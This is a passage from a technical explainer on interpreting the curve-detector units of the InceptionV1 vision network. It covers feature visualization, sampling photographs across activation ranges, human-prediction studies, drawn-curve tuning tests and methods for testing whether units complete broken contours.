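Here x is the image, z is the unit's pre-activation and η is the step size. We use the pre-activation because the ReLU has a slope of zero while the unit is inactive, so a gradient taken through it would leave the image unchanged. For a unit in the first layer, ∂z/∂x is the unit's filter, so the image turns into a copy of the filter. In later layers the gradient depends on which earlier units are active, so it changes as the image changes.

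Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe several objectives for optimizing an image, including a unit's activation at one position and its activation over all positions. Using one position tends to produce a single copy of the unit's pattern, while using all positions, as they did for most of their images, tends to fill the image with copies. A single copy is easier to read for a curve detector, since neighboring arcs can run together into other shapes.

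Plain optimization doesn't work well. It mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Part of the cause seems to be pooling and filters that move in steps of several pixels, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. There are three common remedies:

- Penalize fine detail, for example by blurring the image at every step. This also suppresses genuine edges, which is a serious drawback when looking for lines and curves.
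- Shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- Restrict the image with a learned model of natural photographs. The results look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell what comes from the unit and what comes from the model.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the random transformations and optimized the strengths of waves of different frequencies instead of individual pixels. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy. They ran 2,560 steps, each with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rescaling by up to 5% and rotation by up to 5°. The rotation makes the preferred orientation a little less exact, but it shouldn't cause confusion between neighboring curve detectors, since ten evenly spaced ones would be 36° apart.

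A single image can still mislead by showing only one of the things that excite a unit. The solution in *Feature Visualization* is to optimize several images together and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image, the computer first calculates how strongly every pair of units i and j in a layer fires at the same positions p:

G_ij = Σ_p a_i(p) · a_j(p)

The diversity term is then minus the similarity of these tables, summed over all pairs of images m and n:

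C = −Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} (G_m · G_n) / (|G_m| |G_n|)

Because G adds up over positions, moving the same curve to another part of the picture earns almost no reward.

Visualizing with a diversity term corrected a wrong first guess about unit 143 in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b. The ordinary visualization had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detects fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like color and texture. Visualizations of the mixed3b curve detectors still show curves with the diversity term. This is good evidence that the detectors have no second, equally strong preference, but the method could miss a weaker one because it optimizes only for the strongest response. The diversity term can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

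Visualizations of curve detectors usually show contrasting colors on the two sides of the arc and short lines perpendicular to it. Both features at least partly reflect real responses. The units respond more strongly when the color changes across the arc, and perpendicular lines excite them slightly, though nobody has established why.

### Sampling photographs

An optimized image may look unlike any image the network processes in practice, so the next step is to look at photographs from the training set, each cropped to the unit's receptive field.

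The photographs that produce a unit's strongest responses are very unusual, though many people look only at these. The Circuits thread reports that unit 379 in mixed3b, one of the ten curve detectors, fires in only 11% of cases, and that its positive activations follow a roughly exponential distribution. Suppose we set the maximum at the level that one positive response in a million reaches. If we divide the range from zero to that maximum into ten equal intervals, the lowest contains 75% of the positive responses and the highest about four in a million. The top nine photographs therefore don't show how the unit typically responds, and a purely random sample would miss its strong responses.

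*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* avoids both problems by sampling at random within each of ten equal intervals. Extending the sample to negative pre-activations is also worthwhile because it can show what inhibits the unit.

The photographs that activate unit 379 most strongly contain arcs like the one in its visualization. Those that activate it more weakly contain arcs that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise flawed. Most photographs with activations near zero have straight lines or no arcs, and those with the most negative activations have arcs more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. This gradual decline fits a curve detector. In a polysemantic unit, unrelated subjects would appear somewhere in the range of activations.

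Sampling equal numbers of photographs from each activation interval shows the range of a unit's behavior but not how common each part of that range is. Photographs also can't fully separate the causes of a unit's activation, because properties that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. Separating them requires drawn stimuli, in which researchers can change one property at a time.

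### Grouping units into families

Sometimes a dozen units in one layer detect the same pattern in different orientations or colors, so they are easier to study together. The Circuits researchers grouped such units into families by hand, using visualizations, photographs and the weights to and from neighboring layers.

One can arrange the visualizations of candidate curve detectors by the direction in which each arc bulges. A set of similar units spread around the circle is stronger evidence than a single unit, because an accidental resemblance to a curve would be unlikely to recur at many orientations. The arrangement also exposes gaps, which in the mixed3b family include two large ones at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" units, which respond to arcs at two very different orientations, help fill these gaps, and dictionary learning has since found more curve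 features there.

Grouping by eye produces only a hypothesis about the units, which rotating a stimulus can test.

### Mistakes and how to notice them

Unit 379 is a curve detector, although its top photographs alone could suggest that it detects clocks. Its visualization shows a curve, and the photographs that activate it less strongly contain curves in other objects. Multiplying each input's activation by its weight also shows which part of a photograph excites the unit, and in these photographs that part is the curve.

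A unit can also be mistaken for a curve detector. Unit 406 in mixed4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles.

Visualizations and photographs sometimes both mislead. Several mixed3b units look like ordinary edge or curve detectors but combine many signs of a boundary between objects, such as a change in color or from fine to coarse texture. They mostly ignore the direction of the change. The combination is visible in the weights, which connect these units to detectors for each kind of change.

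Automatic labels have problems of their own. Network Dissection, a method that David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the places where a unit fires strongly with regions that people have labelled in a set of images. It scores each label by the overlap:

score = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

The unit gets the label with the highest score. For unit 372 in mixed3b, that label is "cat", but the unit seems to detect whiskers pointing left. Many units in this layer that look like curve or boundary detectors also get the names of objects. The method can only assign labels from its list, so if the list doesn't include "whisker", the best match may be the animal that has whiskers. A low score, or the name of a complex object on a unit in an early layer, is a sign that the label may be wrong.

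A converted copy of a network can also differ from the original. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used Lucent, a visualization library whose version of InceptionV1 was converted from TensorFlow to PyTorch. This version differed slightly from the original in a normalization layer, which rescales each unit's activity according to the activity of nearby units. These small differences significantly changed the model's behavior. They are easy to miss because the converted network still runs and produces visualizations. Anyone using a converted model should therefore run the same images through both versions and compare the activations layer by layer before looking at any units.

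### Can people predict a unit's response?

This way of searching assumes that people can tell from a few images what a unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly activates it. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

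Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs, where chance was 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 72% for visualizations and 91% for photographs, and experts and laypeople did not differ significantly. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65% for a visualization and 73% for a photograph, so it helps to look at several images, including some that activate the unit least.

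Visualizations are therefore informative, but less so than photographs. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs, but most people want to know how a unit responds to photographs. Borowski and colleagues also noticed that the easier units tended to have clear shapes or object parts, which is encouraging for finding curve detectors.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which visualizations gave people no better idea of what causes a unit to activate than photographs did. A common argument for visualizations is that they show causes, because a photograph of a dog has both eyes and a face, whereas an optimized image might show that only the eyes matter. In the test, crowdworkers saw two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by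 a 90-pixel square. The square was placed to lower the unit's activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. The crowdworkers had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with visualizations, about as often with photographs, and 60% of the time with no reference images.

Both experiments used photographs with extreme activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first test to 767 units in nine models and collected over 130,000 responses. Photographs again helped more than visualizations in every model, giving an accuracy of around 80%. None of the newer models was easier to understand than InceptionV1.

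They then made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50, another convolutional network. When the test photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, accuracy fell almost to chance with visualizations and also fell sharply with photographs. The reference images were still the most extreme ones, so the result strongly supports sampling the whole range of activations.

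Testing every unit of InceptionV1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues released their data to help others develop automatic scores. They also tested two simple measures, based on how concentrated a unit's activity is within an image and how rarely it fires, but neither reliably predicted how well people understood a unit.

### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

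Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network can behave normally on photographs while its visualizations show something unrelated. They started with two class units in the last layer of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for another class, such as donuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimization. In simplified form, the rest of the circuit is:

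B = ReLU(D − k · E)
C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))
A = ReLU(B + C)

The constant k is very large. For a photograph, E = 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. During optimization, E = 0, so C is zero and A responds to donuts. The visualization of A therefore shows donuts, although A does not respond to donuts in photographs. Repeating this for every class unit changed all the visualizations but lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

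A second trick needed no classifier, because it relied on optimized images usually activating units far more than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until the activation exceeds any level that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

People have no reason to plant such a circuit in a network they want to understand, so the researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They measured whether a visualization of a class activates the same earlier units as photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization matched those photographs' activations hardly better than photographs of other classes did. The test covered only class units, for which the correct interpretation is known. The result may not apply to a curve detector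 in mixed3b, which has far fewer layers below it.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least is not enough, in general, to predict its response to another image, or even whether that response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, two units might respond most strongly to the same arc, while one also responds to cat faces at 60% of its maximum. Optimization could return the same image for both. The proof covers visualizations alone, so it doesn't apply to someone who also measures responses between the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm an explanation, and always combining them with other methods.

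Researchers who rely on visualizations had already accepted part of this. *Feature Visualization* concluded in 2017 that the method would never be enough by itself. In 2020, before these tests, Olah and colleagues treated it as one of seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors. But they considered visualizations and photographs together a strong argument, because optimization shows what causes a unit to fire and photographs show whether anything else does.

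The remaining disagreement is about that causal claim. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the unit's activation, including the donut in the altered network, but the same pattern might not activate the unit in a photograph. Comparing optimized images with photographs that activate the unit would expose this particular alteration, since the photographs would show feathers and the optimized images would show donuts. For unit 379, both show arcs at the same orientation, which makes it a good candidate for measurement.

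## Measuring what a candidate unit responds to

Visualizations and photographs suggest what a unit detects. Researchers test this by recording the unit's response to many inputs, including ones that should not activate it. The Circuits researchers did this in 2020 for the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, although they carried out the most laborious parts only for unit 379.

### How often the unit fires

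Across patches of ImageNet photographs, unit 379 fires only 11% of the time, and its pre-activation averages about −200. The scale of pre-activations is arbitrary, but the two figures together show that most patches leave the unit well below its threshold.

Unit 379's positive activations become exponentially less frequent as they get stronger, so strong responses are rare even among the cases in which the unit fires. Whether it should be called a "curve detector" depends partly on how much those rare cases matter.

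### Labelling photographs by hand

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labelled more than 800 photographs without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. The sample contained a fixed number of photographs from each activation range 100 units wide. He used four classes:

- Curve: an arc with an orientation similar to the one in the unit's visualization, crossing most of the image.
- Imperfect curve: a similar arc with at least one clear defect. It might be too flat, slightly rotated or interrupted by an angle.
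- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: an arc more than 45° away from the unit's orientation.

The classes fell into clearly different ranges of activation, with curves at the top. But unit 379 also responded to many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. The researchers used attribution to see which earlier units had driven unit 379 on these images, and found that many of them contained faint curves. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge, because after looking at hundreds of arcs he began to see afterimages. The researchers concluded that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person does.

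They may be right, but the argument is partly circular. Their attribution pictures are made of the patterns that excite earlier units, many of which detect lines and small curves, so a picture will tend to look like a curve whenever unit 379 fires. A fairer check would mix the disputed images with images that don't activate the unit, and ask new people which ones contain an arc.

### Weighing weak and strong responses

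Two common measures of a detector are precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases it detects. Plotting one against the other at every threshold gives a precision-recall curve. The researchers decided not to publish one for unit 379.

Their reason was that recall would depend mostly on labelling errors. Nearly all patches activate the unit weakly or not at all, so a few labels from that range represent an enormous number of patches. If one range contains half of all patches and the labeller sees 50 images from it, mislabelling one image as a curve adds 1% of the whole dataset to the estimated number of curves. That could easily exceed the number of patches that strongly activate the unit. In the actual labels, most of the estimated curves did fall in the range of weak or absent responses. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling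 errors and the rarity of clear curves.

They instead measured how much each level of activation contributes to the unit's average, or expected, activation:

E[a] = Σ_x x · P(a = x)

Each activation level contributes its value times its probability to the unit's mean activation. Suppose that, of 1,000 patches, 890 produce no activation, 100 without curves each produce an activation of 1, and 10 with curves each produce 12. Curves account for 9% of the cases in which the unit fires, but they supply 120 of the total activation of 220, or 55%.

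The example is invented, but the researchers also found a 55% share for curves and imperfect curves combined. They took this as support for calling unit 379 a curve detector, and attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire.

Expected activation gives more weight to strong responses than a count of firings does. For example, suppose that when the unit fires, its activation follows an exponential distribution with mean s. Activations above a level t then make up e^(−t/s) of the firings but contribute (1 + t/s) · e^(−t/s) of the expected activation.

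| Activation above | Share of firings | Share of expected activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × average | 37% | 74% |
| 2 × average | 14% | 41% |
| 3 × average | 5% | 20% |
| 5 × average | 0.7% | 4% |

Moderate responses account for most of the weight. The clear arcs that produce the strongest responses contribute little, so the 55% figure must come largely from less striking images. The researchers considered the measure conservative because strong responses may matter more to the network than their share suggests. Max pooling, for example, passes on only the largest value in each neighborhood.

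A more serious problem with this measure is that broadening the description can never lower the score. Calling unit 379 a detector of "curves or straight edges" could add images to the matching class but not remove any, so the share would stay at 55% or rise.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures for this kind of bias. The researchers either deleted a random half of a unit's correct labels or doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones to random inputs. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), the area under the precision-recall curve, and the overlap score that Network Dissection uses. The share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description never fell when wrong labels were added. Most failures occurred with concepts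 that are rare in the data, as clear curves are.

Oikarinen and colleagues call that share "recall", because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity. Someone who treats the unit as a curve detector would call the same number "precision". Papers may use these terms differently, so their definitions are worth checking before comparing their figures.

A unit's strongest responses can give a misleading picture of what it detects. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in AlexNet, an earlier convolutional network, for which 59 of the 60 most strongly activating photographs showed Monarch butterflies. But 72 of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else, over 99% of the photographs above it were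 not of butterflies.

The last figure overstates the problem, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch. Even a unit that fired for every Monarch and for a tenth of the other photographs would produce about 58 false alarms per hit. Still, the unit misses too many Monarchs at a strict threshold and fires for too many other things at a loose one. Gale and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers of such networks contain no object detectors. They didn't test curves, but we can also ask how often a suitable curve fails to activate unit 379. This is hard to measure with photographs because clear curves are rare and nobody has labelled them all.

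### Rotating photographs

One way to get more curves is to rotate photographs that already activate a unit. Olah and colleagues did this and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each unit's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, much like a bell curve. As one unit stopped responding, the next began to respond, and together they covered the full circle apart from a few gaps. A plot of all ten units' responses against the angle of rotation is called a joint tuning curve.

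This is good evidence that the ten units detect rotated versions of the same pattern. It doesn't establish what the pattern is, because rotating a photograph rotates everything in it, including textures and shadows. Ten detectors for clock rims, each at a different angle, could produce a similar plot.

The patch used in this test should be larger than the unit's receptive field, because rotating a square leaves empty corners, whose straight borders could affect the unit. For a receptive field of 91 pixels, the original patch must be at least 91 × √2, or about 129, pixels wide.

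### Drawing curves

Drawings let researchers change one property of a curve while keeping everything else fixed. The photographs had suggested that orientation and curvature matter most to these units, so the Circuits researchers drew arcs over a range of both. They plotted each unit's responses as a map, with orientation on the horizontal axis and curvature on the vertical axis.

Simple drawings of arcs activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. The most effective arcs had about the same orientation and curvature as the arc in the unit's visualization.

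In a bell curve, a value 24 standard deviations out would essentially never occur, but the activations of unit 379 have a much longer tail. If the tail stays exponential that far out, and the standard deviation describes activations after the ReLU, about one natural patch in 600,000 reaches that value. With 784 positions in each of about 1.3 million photographs, ImageNet would contain well over a thousand such patches. The drawings therefore activate the unit about as strongly as the best natural curves do, so they probably don't push it into a range that it never reaches in photographs.

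The strong responses form a triangle on the map. Nearly straight arcs activate the unit over only a narrow range of orientations, and tighter arcs activate it over a wider range. This is because a tighter arc contains more orientations, from only one in a straight line to all of them in a complete circle. In a window 91 pixels wide, an arc with a radius of 240 pixels turns through 22°, one with a radius of 120 pixels through 45°, and one with a radius of 60 pixels through 99°. After a small rotation, some part of a tight arc still runs in the direction the unit responds to.

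The researchers also varied the color of the curves and whether the shapes were filled in. These changes had little effect on the units' responses, as photographs had suggested. Color still mattered somewhat, since the units respond more strongly when the color changes across the arc, as visualizations of the units had suggested.

The researchers use the name "combing" for the units' slight preference for small lines perpendicular to the arc. They found it in line detectors too, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They considered several explanations:

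- Man-made curves often come with such lines, as wheels do with their spokes and clock faces with their minute marks.
- Combing might help later units detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines might make an arc stand out more from its surroundings than a plain background does.
- Combing might be a side effect of how the network builds these units. Edge units in conv2d1 receive inhibition from perpendicular lines, and a positive response to those lines may be an easy way to limit other responses.

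None of these explanations has clearly better support than the others. If the first is right, combing reflects something the network learned about the world, whereas if the last is right, it is a shortcut with no visual purpose.

### Telling a curve from a corner

The curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii, and even respond somewhat to straight edges at the right orientation. They might therefore respond to almost any shape with roughly the right orientation. The researchers could not test every possible shape, so they chose angles, which bend the same way as curves but at a single point.

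An angle has only two directions, one for each arm, so the response map for angles shows two separate lines instead of a filled triangle. On each line, one arm lies along the arc that the unit responds to. The response is strongest where the two lines meet, because the angle there is most like the preferred curve. Weaker responses appear where one arm lies along the arc but the other points outward instead of inward.

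The researchers then rounded the corner in stages until it became a smooth arc. At each stage the strongest response increased, and the space between the two lines filled in. The triangle appears because rounding the corner adds the directions between those of the two arms.

This series is the best test for separating a curve detector from a corner detector. A corner detector should respond less as the corner gets rounder, whereas these units respond more. Comparing one angle with one arc would be much weaker evidence, because the two might also differ in length, size or position.

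The hand-built arch unit behaves in the same way. A roof shape, with one arm rising at 45° and the other falling at 45°, fully activates the unit's two side inputs. Neither arm is level at the center, so the horizontal edge unit gives only 0.4. The total is 1 + 0.4 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.9, compared with 1.5 for an arch. A curve detector built from edge units therefore responds moderately to angles without needing a second function.

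### Small changes with large effects

Thin streaks, which the researchers call wisps, run through the triangles in the response maps, and a barely visible change in orientation or curvature can move the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers concluded that the curve detectors are fragile, and found similar irregularities as early as the edge units in conv2d1.

The gaps that single Gabor filters leave between positions may be part of the cause. A slight rotation moves each piece of an arc by a different fraction of a pixel, so some pieces may fall into gaps while others move out of them. The complex Gabor units reduce this problem but may not remove it.

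The sweep probably understates the fragility, because it changes only two properties and doesn't search for the worst case. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, did search for it. For each unit and photograph, they looked for the small change in pixels that would alter the response most, and divided this largest change by the unit's normal variation:

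sensitivity = (average largest change in response) / (standard deviation over ordinary photographs)

In an ordinary ResNet-50, deliberate changes to the images shifted the responses of units in the last layer before the classifier by more than 10 standard deviations on average. Recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, which helps recognize objects, were about a tenth as sensitive. Networks trained on deliberately altered images were slightly less sensitive than the monkey sites. The figure for monkeys is a lower bound because the researchers had to use an imperfect model of the cortex to find the image changes.

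These units come much later in their network than mixed3b, so the figure of 10 standard deviations doesn't apply to curve detectors. But the study shows that a unit can look selective over thousands of ordinary images and still respond strongly to a slightly altered image of something else. Guo and colleagues also produced this effect in monkeys. Image changes only slightly larger than turning one pixel from black to white raised a site's response to its least preferred category to the level of its most preferred one.

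Someone measuring a curve detector should draw each arc several times with tiny shifts and rotations, and report both the average and the spread of the responses. A single drawing at each orientation might fall on a streak or between two streaks.

### Radial tuning curves

A full response map for every unit takes up a lot of space. Radial tuning curves can show a whole family of units in one picture. They plot stimulus orientation as the angle around a circle and response as the distance from the center, so a narrowly tuned unit looks like a single petal.

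*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes how to make such a plot. The researchers drew curves with different angles and curvatures in every patch of an image. They took the highest activation over all patches, and then the highest over all images with the same angle. This makes the plot easy to read but hides the wisps and the effect of curvature. A unit that responds to only one radius at each angle would produce the same petal as one that responds to many.

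*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* and *Structuring Sparsity* both repeated the drawn-curve test on the original units, and again found that each responds to a limited range of orientations. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) used drawn curves to compare the learned units with hand-built copies. Similar tests work for other features. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes one for units that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, using images that combine the two.

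### From layer to layer

InceptionV1 has curve units in four consecutive layers, and their tuning changes from one layer to the next.

| Layer | Curve units | Response to drawn curves |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Concentric curves and combed edges | One main range of orientations, with a weak response 180° away |
| mixed3a | Ordinary curves | One main range, still with a weak response 180° away |
| mixed3b | The ten curve detectors | One clean range |
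| mixed4a | Curved parts of objects | Sometimes several ranges |

Concentric-curve units respond to several small, nested arcs with the same orientation. Because the arcs have different radii, the researchers believe these units help later ones tolerate a wide range of sizes. Combed-edge units respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out from it at right angles. They also respond to curves and feed into later curve detectors, which may help explain where combing comes from.

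The researchers call the weak response on the opposite side an echo. The middle parts of two arcs that bulge in opposite directions run in the same direction, so a unit that relies too heavily on the middle will respond a little to the wrong arc. The hand-built arch unit did this when it had no inhibition, giving 0.5 for a cup at double contrast compared with 4.5 for an arch.

*Structuring Sparsity* points to a way of describing this mathematically. A tuning curve can be written as a sum of waves around the circle of orientations:

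r(θ) = a₁ cos θ + a₂ cos 2θ + a₃ cos 3θ

Here θ is the angular distance from the preferred orientation. At θ = 0, the three waves add up to a₁ + a₂ + a₃. At θ = 180°, they give −a₁ + a₂ − a₃. Only the second wave has the same value at both angles, so it can produce an echo, while the other two suppress it. *Structuring Sparsity* uses the second wave to explain why some families repeat every 180° instead of every 360°. The weaker echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a may have the same cause, but the paper does not test this.

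The echoes are gone by mixed3b. In mixed4a, it is harder to tell whether a unit detects a shape or an object. Unit 406, which detects tilted circles such as the tops of cups, responds to drawn curves mainly in one range of orientations, but also at two other angles. Many of the curved units in this layer are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which seems to specialize in three-dimensional shape. The researchers acknowledge that labelling a unit "curve" or "cup" in this layer is a judgement call.

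### What to ask of a measurement

Cammarata supplied the labels without seeing the activations, but he knew what the unit was supposed to detect, and the four classes closely match the pattern that the researchers had already noticed in photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a description on data other than the data that suggested it. A second labeller would have shown how often two people agree on an imperfect curve, which matters because the figure of 55% includes that class. Disagreement mainly about faint arcs would support the claim that the remaining 45% contains many labelling errors.

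The activation distribution, the hand labels and the share of expected activation describe only unit 379. The tests with rotated photographs and drawn curves cover all ten units in the family, so they support the claim that the units have similar tuning. They don't show that curves make up 55% of the expected activation of the other nine, some of which might respond more often to something else.

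A sweep over orientation and radius can only reveal how a unit responds to those two properties. If unit 379 also responded to some texture, plain arcs on a plain background would never show it. The labelled photographs cover more kinds of image, but 800 are too few to find something rare, and the class "unrelated" groups together everything without a curve. One way to look for a second function is to sort that class further and check whether any one subject keeps appearing among the images that activate the unit.

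The 2024 and 2026 studies show that other people can reproduce the tuning curves, but they are not independent tests. Both used the same network and followed the original method for drawing curves, and Cammarata is also an author of the 2026 study. A stronger test would use curves that someone else has traced in photographs, with their orientation and radius measured before anyone runs the network.

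## Partial, broken and occluded contours

Contours in photographs are rarely whole, because other objects cover parts of them and edges disappear where the two sides match in brightness and color. If a curve detector still fires when part of its arc is missing, it may be adding up the parts that remain, in which case its response should shrink as more of the arc disappears. The network may instead be performing contour completion, which means it responds to the missing part as if it were present, so that the unit fires more than the visible parts can explain.

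### Responses to the parts that remain

The hand-built corner unit adds the inputs from its two arms to a bias of −1. If one arm is missing, the total is 1 − 1 = 0 and the unit stays inactive. Raising the bias to −0.5 lets the unit respond to a single arm, with an output of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the whole corner. But a T-junction that contains the corner, which gave 0 before, now also gives 0.5, so the output can't distinguish half a corner from a corner with an extra arm.

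The arch unit's activation, with three pieces and a bias of −1.5, drops from 1.5 to 0.5 when any one piece is missing. With two pieces missing, the pre-activation is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the unit is inactive. To make it fire for a single piece, the bias has to be above −1. At −0.8, a single piece gives 0.2, but so does a straight line. No bias can separate the two cases, because both supply a total input of exactly 1. A unit of this kind can tolerate missing parts only by becoming less selective.

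The learned units in conv2d2 also fire moderately for incomplete shapes. For example, a small curve that follows a detector's preferred line for a short stretch activates it somewhat. This response and unit 379's weaker responses to imperfect arcs are both consistent with units that add up whatever is visible. But the arcs the Circuits researchers drew had no gaps, so the responses to them don't show how much of an arc unit 379 needs.

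### How to test for completion

The test starts with a drawn arc that strongly excites the unit. For a mixed3b curve detector, this could be an arc with a 60-pixel radius, of which a length of about 103 pixels fits into the largest receptive field. Gaps of 10, 20 and 40 pixels then remove about 10%, 19% and 39% of the visible arc. Each gap should appear in the middle and near either end, because the unit may depend more on some parts than on others. Every drawing is worth repeating with tiny shifts, as with complete arcs.

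The next step is to predict the response from the fragments. Call the two visible pieces A and B, and record the unit's pre-activation z for each piece alone, for both together and for a blank background. The surplus is

S = z(A and B) − z(A) − z(B) + z(blank)

The last term is there because z(A) and z(B) both include the bias. If the unit only adds up its inputs, S is zero, whereas completion should make S positive.

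Pre-activations are essential here. The left and right pieces of an arch each give the arch unit an activation of 0, but together they give 0.5. Someone comparing activations would conclude that the unit responds more to the whole arch than to its pieces combined, although the unit only adds its inputs and applies a threshold. With pre-activations, the surplus is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.

Covering the gap with an occluder creates another problem because the occluder has its own edges. Suppose a small patch with a horizontal upper edge covers the center of the arch. The table shows how the arch unit responds.

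| Drawing | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Blank background | −1.5 | 0 |
| Left or right piece alone | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both side pieces, blank gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occluder alone | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both side pieces and occluder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Complete arch | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The occluder restores the full response because its upper edge replaces the missing piece, although the result looks like perfect completion. With A as the two side pieces and B as the occluder, the same formula gives 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, which indicates no completion. Other occluders would have the opposite effect. For example, one with an edge at 135° on the left side of the arch would inhibit the unit and could hide any completion that did occur.

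The test needs both blank gaps and occluders, with occluders of several shapes and contrasts. An occluder with zero contrast against the background is a blank gap. If changing the contrast affects the response to the occluder alone in the same way as the response to the covered arc, the occluder's edges are probably causing the change.

In a real network, a positive surplus doesn't prove that the unit fills in the gap. The layers below it also have thresholds and pooling steps, so two fragments can jointly activate an earlier unit that neither activates alone. One control is to shift or rotate a fragment so that it no longer continues the other. If the surplus remains, it doesn't depend on the fragments forming a contour. If it disappears, it does depend on their alignment, but it could still come from an earlier unit that responds only to two aligned fragments, without any filling in.

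A more direct check is whether earlier units positioned inside the gap respond as they do when the contour is present. In a feedforward network, where signals only travel from earlier layers to later ones, receptive fields limit where this can happen. A conv2d2 unit has a receptive field 19 pixels across, so in the middle of a blank 40-pixel gap it receives the same input as on an empty background and must respond the same way. Only units whose receptive fields reach the visible pieces can complete the contour across such a gap, which means units in mixed3a or later.

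### Illusory contours

Most experiments on completion in networks have used illusory figures. In a Kanizsa square, four black discs, each with a wedge cut out, mark the corners of a square. People see the square's edges continue between the discs, where the image is uniform.

Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, used a version in which the discs are turned slightly, so the sides of the square seem to bulge outward ("fat") or inward ("thin"). They replaced the output layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with a single unit for telling fat from thin. They trained only the weights into that unit, using 22,000 figures in which real curves connected the discs. The error rate was 2.7% on 2,128 new figures.

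Baker and colleagues then removed the connecting curves, covered the figures with random noise and lowered the contrast until AlexNet was right about 75% of the time. Over 100,000 trials, they correlated the brightness of each noise pixel with the network's output. An earlier study had used a similar method on people and found that noise between the discs influences their answers, even though the figure itself is blank there. In AlexNet, noise at the discs affected the output, but noise between them did not. When the connecting curves were left in, noise along them did affect the output, so the method can detect such an influence.

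The experiment shows what one output unit relied on. The angle of each disc was enough to give the answer, so a unit in a middle layer might have responded to the missing sides without affecting the decision. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) object to the title of Baker's paper for this reason in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*. They argue that illusory contours should appear in a network's internal activity, though not necessarily as anything that looks like the contour.

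One study tested a later version of Inception on three kinds of drawing: a complete triangle, its three corners with the middle of each side missing, and the same corners turned so that they no longer line up. It recorded the activity of the 2,048 units in the layer before the output for each drawing. The study's closure score is positive if the activity for the complete triangle is more similar to the activity for the aligned corners than to the activity for the misaligned ones.

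The score was positive and rose as the visible parts of the sides got longer, as measures of closure in people also do. Kim and colleagues then changed the training to find out where the effect came from:

- Networks trained on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels showed no closure.
- An untrained network showed a little, which suggests that the architecture contributes something.
- A network trained on real photographs with randomly shuffled labels also showed a weaker effect, so the structure of the images matters even without meaningful labels.

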